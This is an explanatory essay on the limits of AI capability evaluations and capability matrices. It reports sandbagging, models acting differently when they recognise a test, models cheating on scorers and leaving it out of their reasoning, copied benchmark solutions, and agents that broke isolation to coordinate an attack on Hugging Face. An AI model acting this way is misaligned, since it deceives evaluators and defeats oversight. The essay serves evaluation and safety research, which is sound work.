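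For someone filling in a capability matrix, this is more encouraging than two out of five suggests. The evaluator has to record the level a model can reach, which doesn't require knowing why the first score was low. The reason matters more for deciding whether to trust the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had already found that a few good examples were often enough to recover hidden ability. Rewarding a model for better answers also worked in many cases, but less reliably.

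The method requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. It also requires a correct answer to train on, and examples from other kinds of test didn't work in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Needing a correct answer is a serious limitation at the frontier, where evaluators may want to know whether a model can do something no person has done.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to a model that starts sandbagging without being trained to. Such a model might be easier to catch because it reasons openly about its plan, or it might resist the training. The experiment involved one team of evaluators and tests with clear right answers, so it can't give a general detection rate. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch today's models, but they recommend training models on the same kind of task as the test as a precaution.

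### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that the model regards a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

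cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is fair, because a reader can't correct a score without knowing whether it is too high or too low. In June, Anthropic had described the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far. Google has a similar problem with Gemini 4 Argon, whose evaluation awareness is much higher than its predecessor's. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* finds evidence in both directions about how much this matters.

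Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, although people fear that a model will behave better when it knows someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared their behaviour in the test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

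The reason seems to be that the models misunderstood the test. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had reason to ignore the warnings, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the study covered only six models. Still, the study makes any fixed correction for evaluation awareness hard to defend, because the error depends on what the model thinks the test is for.

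Nearly all of this evidence concerns propensity rather than capability. A model that recognises a chemistry exam may well answer just as many questions correctly as it would if it didn't, so high test awareness alone doesn't show that a matrix entry is too low. It does make sandbagging harder to rule out, because a model has to recognise a test to treat it differently.

Evaluators try to make tests more realistic, and OpenAI bases some of its tests on anonymised real conversations. But a model can detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses from its tools, and Infobae reports that each generation is better at this than the last, so an environment realistic enough for one model may need rebuilding for the next. Observing models in real use avoids the problem, but it happens too late to inform the decision to release them and is unsuitable for measuring weapons skills.

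### How wide a safety margin should be

Any method of elicitation can miss some of a model's capability, so a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before the measured level reaches the dangerous one. OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-6 Astra as High for biology serves the same purpose without a number. AISI's figures for cyber tasks allow a rough estimate of how wide a numerical margin would have to be.

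Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches an 80% time horizon of 40 hours. It tests every six months, using 2.5 million tokens. A full token budget could give a horizon seven times as long (14 hours instead of 2). The horizon also doubles about every 4.7 months, so it could grow by a factor of $2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$ before the next test. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 17, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards when a test shows a horizon of about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

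If the developer tests with 50 million tokens instead, it needs only the factor of 2.4 and can wait until the test shows about 16.5 hours. Good elicitation is expensive, but a wide margin forces the developer to restrict many models that are far from dangerous.

A margin based on past errors can also be too narrow for the next model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the gap between scores at low and high token limits has been growing. Such a margin also doesn't account for a model that fails for a reason nobody has measured, such as sandbagging on a task for which evaluators have no correct answer.

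### Questions the model has already seen

The recorded level can also be too high, often because of contamination, where a model saw the test questions or answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. AI developers often train models on the same projects, which include the original fixes.

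OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. That doesn't show how much memory raised the scores, but GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is a better indication. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score.

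Evaluators usually keep test questions private so that models aren't trained on them. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, contrary to what it had first reported. It corrected its *System Card* (2025) by replacing a chart of scores on those questions with scores from a semi-private set that wasn't in the training data. Evaluators can also write questions about events after the training data ends, as OpenAI did with recent browser vulnerabilities. Such questions soon get old, though, and outsiders can't check private ones for mistakes.

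### Faulty questions

Mistakes in test questions can raise or lower a score. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and then its intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and found several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Effect on the score | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task doesn't mention, such as the name of a function | Too low | 35.5% of audited problems in Verified |
| Tests require whole features that the task doesn't mention | Too low | 18.8% of audited problems in Verified |
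| Instructions point to the wrong behaviour | Too low | Found in Pro |
| Tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Too high | 4.1% to 9.4% of tasks in Pro |

OpenAI audited only the 138 problems in Verified that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% of them were faulty. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that never guessed a hidden requirement or remembered one from training would score at most about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress may have seemed slow partly because there was little left to gain. OpenAI was also unlikely to find tests that were too easy, because it chose problems that a model often failed, and problems with such tests would mostly be among the other 362.

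SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while teams of five engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

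The engineers judged that about a quarter of the tasks had faults that mainly lower the score, which leaves about 75% that a model could pass fairly. Yet the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed some tasks that the engineers thought unfair, perhaps by guessing the project's conventions correctly or, worse, by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The same score can thus contain errors in both directions, so an evaluator can't fix it by adding or subtracting a few points.

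Careful review helps, but it is slow and doesn't catch everything. SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI later recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after the second audit. AI agents now make audits cheaper, but engineers found far more of the tests that check too little, which make a model look more capable than it is.

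### Cheating on the scorer

Models also raise their scores by taking shortcuts that the rules forbid. METR's three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from one such case. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating, successful or not, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

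AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and people read the transcripts behind the results it publishes. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results. Simpler checks don't work well, because models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning and described it as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards. Manual review takes time that evaluators may not have before a release, and it will become less reliable if models learn to cheat in ways reviewers don't recognise.

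Cheating also makes comparisons between developers unreliable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. If an evaluator doesn't correct for cheating, the models that cheat the most may get the highest scores in a table.

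A low cheating rate can also be misleading, because a model may cheat less when it is told that it is being tested. In one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results are from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by peralice (2026), who did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If they hold up, evaluators might get capability scores less distorted by cheating if they tell a model that it is in a test, but they would learn less about how it behaves outside tests.

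When evaluators find cheating, the best correction is usually to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, after discovering 11 cases where a group of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. With the leaked answers blocked, the agents still solved eight of the 11, and Anthropic lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points and understated what the agents could do without the leaked answers.

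## Why no capability matrix is complete

Even if every value in a capability matrix is right, the matrix can miss a danger. It may have no row for an ability that nobody thought to list, or no test of several abilities together. The hardest task may be too easy to show how capable a system is. The system, or the tools people use with it, may have changed since the test.

### Capabilities nobody listed

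Evaluators can test only for abilities they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect this to become a bigger problem, because AI systems learn from different material than people do and may develop abilities that no person has. Their hypothetical example is a language model that has also trained on genomic data and notices biological threats that human experts miss.

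Capability matrices also have gaps for more ordinary reasons. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities when deciding which threats to test. Evaluators also prefer tasks that a computer can score, which, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, biases tests towards clear-cut problems. That bias often makes models look better at everyday work than they are. When METR added tasks that require judgment in November 2026, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But some harmful work is messy too, such as fraud that depends on winning someone's trust over several weeks, and a matrix without a row for it provides no evidence about whether a model can do it.

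Whole systems can be missing too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Developers also have models that outsiders never see. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic showed METR the test scores of three internal models that were better than any public one.

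### Combinations nobody tested

Capabilities combine in far too many ways to test every combination, so a table usually has separate rows for abilities that an attacker would use together. Low values in all of those rows don't always mean the risk is low. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with partial skill at each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt.

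Several systems can also combine their abilities. METR found that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Tests of single agents leave out abilities that depend on interacting with other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR acknowledging that none of the tasks in its original suite involve interacting with other autonomous agents. METR thought that coordinating or competing would probably make tasks harder, but cooperation can also make an attack much easier.

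Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at each. One agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the attack. If 700 agents each try separately, the chance that at least one completes it is still only about 0.07%. If they share what they find, however, only one agent has to succeed at each step, and the chance of completing the attack rises above 99%. (This assumes that every agent tries every step, that their attempts are independent, and that a solution found by one agent works for the rest.)

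Tests of single agents could have supplied the 1% figures, but an evaluator would have combined them this way only if they already expected the agents to share their findings. The tests also couldn't have shown whether isolated agents would find a way to communicate or choose to cooperate.

To record a collective ability, evaluators have to test the group of agents as a single system. AISI and Irregular reported an average cost of about $10 per run for short cyber tasks. At that rate, one attempt with 1,200 agents would cost about $12,000. Testing the same number of agents without any communication would also be worthwhile, because the Hugging Face incident shows that agents can coordinate on an attack, but not how much more they achieved by doing so.

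### Levels above the hardest task

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR estimates a model's ability by finding tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who works at METR, describes the task suite as nearly saturated. Few of the suite's tasks took eight hours or longer, and the times for long tasks were more often estimated than measured. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

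AI models also soon solved nearly all of mathematicians' hardest test questions for them. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Even a much better model could now score only slightly higher than Astra.

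Harder tasks let a suite measure more capable models, but perhaps not for long. METR's November update includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, models would reach the limit of a suite with tasks up to four times as long in about seven months. Timing even one person on the longest task would take four working weeks.

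### Changes since the test

A new tool can make an entry out of date even when the developer hasn't changed the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

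Developers also change the models. Further training can add skills, and two checkpoints with the same name may differ. For example, the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's Cooling Tower attack, which the older one had never done. A matrix with one column for "Mythos Preview" would be wrong about one of the two checkpoints.

Entries go out of date faster when progress speeds up. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the previous record holder. By early March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

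In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimate is right, a six-month-old matrix entry for an Anthropic model is now about as out of date as a one-year-old entry used to be. But the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

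A date on each entry helps, but a fixed expiry date isn't enough. Evaluators should also repeat a test when the developer trains the model further, when the model gains a new tool, or when someone publishes a much better harness for a similar model.

### From "not shown in tests" to "cannot do harm"

These gaps matter most when a developer uses low test scores to argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of a system's development until the system is no longer used.

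The simplest version for AI is an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains, the developer claims that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to.

Goemans and colleagues work out such an argument for cyberattacks. In their main example, the developer claims that a system can't raise a technical person without security expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators test this with two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To know which score would show that the system helps, they also need to know how well people at each level do with only an internet search.

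To get from poor scores on the puzzles to "no unacceptable cyber risk", the developer needs roughly four premises:

1. The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm with the system.
2. A system that fails the test tasks can't give real attackers meaningful help.
3. The evaluators drew out at least as much of the system's ability as attackers could.
4. If someone uses the system for a new kind of attack, the developer will notice and respond in time.

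Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is sensible if the same attacks are easy for people and for AI. But models fail at some puzzles that most people find easy and do well on science questions that most people can't answer. An attack that looks difficult to a human expert might be the easiest for a particular model, and the developer may not have tested it.

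The link between test tasks and real attacks is also uncertain. If a system answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from that set. Results can vary widely even among tasks that take people about the same time. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who chose only tasks from the failing third would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 couldn't do tasks of this length. Developers may also have a commercial incentive to pick tasks that their system does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

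Barnett and Thiergart mainly criticize the premise about drawing out the system's ability. They argue that tests can never show an upper limit on what a system can do, and the jump from 5% to 71% supports them. However, they acknowledge that an argument about misuse needs only a limit on what attackers can get out of the system. Evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to train the model and access to versions that don't refuse.

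This makes the premise fairly plausible for amateur attackers. It is less plausible for states, which may have private collections of software flaws to train a model on. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, evaluators lose most of their advantage. The premise is weakest for a system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no evaluator or attacker has drawn out.

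The fourth premise is more about how the developer responds to new attacks than about inability. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not be able to test for new kinds of attack in advance, so they rely on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They explain that this could fail because harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and because companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model at all.

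The template treats each claim as either true or false, but its creators suggest that future versions could use probabilities. If each of the four premises were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would have to be nearly 99% likely. A system could still be harmless if one premise were false, but the test results would no longer be enough to show it.

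### Do simpler abilities appear first?

Defenders of this approach reply that evaluators should get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. For example, a model should be able to break into a poorly defended network before it can break into a well-defended one. If today's model lacks the simpler ability, known as a precursor, the developer assumes that somewhat more capable models will be safe until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart say that Anthropic's original safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework both explicitly include such a safety buffer.

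They consider the assumption poorly supported. The second ability might appear too soon after the first for the developer to run another test, or a single improvement might produce both at once. A better harness could do this, since it can improve performance on easy and hard tasks at the same time.

Cyber testing so far gives some support to defenders of capability matrices. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about two years before their first expert-level ones. In AISI's simulated network attack, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and never finished, and the newer Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cyber before it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

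But in all of these cases, evaluators had already listed the ability and built tests at several levels of difficulty, so the results don't show how often an unlisted ability appears without warning. A suite with no multi-agent tasks couldn't have included a precursor to the attack by 700 agents.

Even when the precursor comes first, the warning may be too short. Suppose a developer considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and treats 10 hours as the warning level. The gap is two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would shrink to four months, and a developer that tests every six months could miss the warning.

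### Searching for missing capabilities

An AI model can help extend a capability matrix by suggesting rows. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents a method called ACE, in which a "scientist" model divides a subject into areas and each area into capabilities. The model then writes problems for each capability, solves them and checks the solutions.

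Testing every capability can be expensive, so ACE also chooses which ones to test. It converts the description of each capability into 512 numbers, then reduces them to two, which give its position on a map. Similar capabilities should be close together. ACE tests two capabilities at random and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every point on the map and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests the capability that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, updates the map and repeats the process.

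The researchers tried ACE on mathematics with OpenAI's o4-mini as the scientist model. It produced 78 capabilities in ten areas and 8,529 problems. An overall average would hide some of the differences they found between models. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly better at geometry and probability, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at linear algebra and differential equations.

In a manual check of 180 problems, 172 had correct solutions and eight had faulty ones. The automatic check had wrongly rejected 14 of the 172 and caught seven of the eight. Catching seven of eight is a good result, but eight faulty solutions are too few to give a reliable error rate. Many problems for the same capability were also too similar.

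ACE is better at filling in a known subject than at finding something unexpected. In the experiments, the scientist model wrote the whole list of capabilities before testing began, although Afkanpour and colleagues want later versions to add more during testing. ACE discards problems that the scientist model can't solve, which makes it hard to test a system much stronger than the scientist. The map also relies on related capabilities having similar scores, so it could miss a dangerous ability in an area where the system is otherwise weak. Mathematics is an unusually easy subject for this method because its problems have clear answers.

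In open-ended red teaming, human testers try to cause harm with a system, or get it to cause harm, without a fixed list of tasks. They can follow up a surprising result immediately, so they may find an ability that nobody had listed. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on their skill, time and access. A matrix should record those details alongside any "nothing found" entry.

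Monitoring after release can reveal uses that neither method anticipated. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch how people use the system and products built on it, and exchange information about new attacks with governments and other companies. Such monitoring finds some dangers only after someone has exploited them, and works badly for models people can run on their own computers. The Hugging Face attack showed that developers also need to monitor models before release.

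### What coverage could mean

None of these methods can measure what percentage of a system's capabilities a matrix covers, because there is no agreed way to count capabilities. ACE's 78 capabilities are 100% of the list that o4-mini wrote. If o4-mini had divided mathematics into 200 narrower capabilities, testing 78 of them would have counted as 39% coverage, even with the same problems.

Evaluators can still report how much of a particular list their tests cover. For example, they could say that their tests cover nine of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and name the five that are missing. They could also take a random sample of what people ask a system to do and report how much of it resembles their tests. That would be useful for judging everyday performance, but the sample would probably include few rare and dangerous uses.

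Another option is to measure how often a search still finds something new. Suppose red-teamers have recorded 200 successful attempts to misuse a system, and 30 of those used a method that appears only once in the record. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula, puts the chance that the next success will use a new method at about 30 in 200, or 15%. If that falls to 1% after more testing, the red-teamers are unlikely to find much more by continuing the same way. But the estimate applies only to similar people using similar methods. A state with secret knowledge of software flaws, or a thousand agents working together, might have a much higher chance of finding something new.
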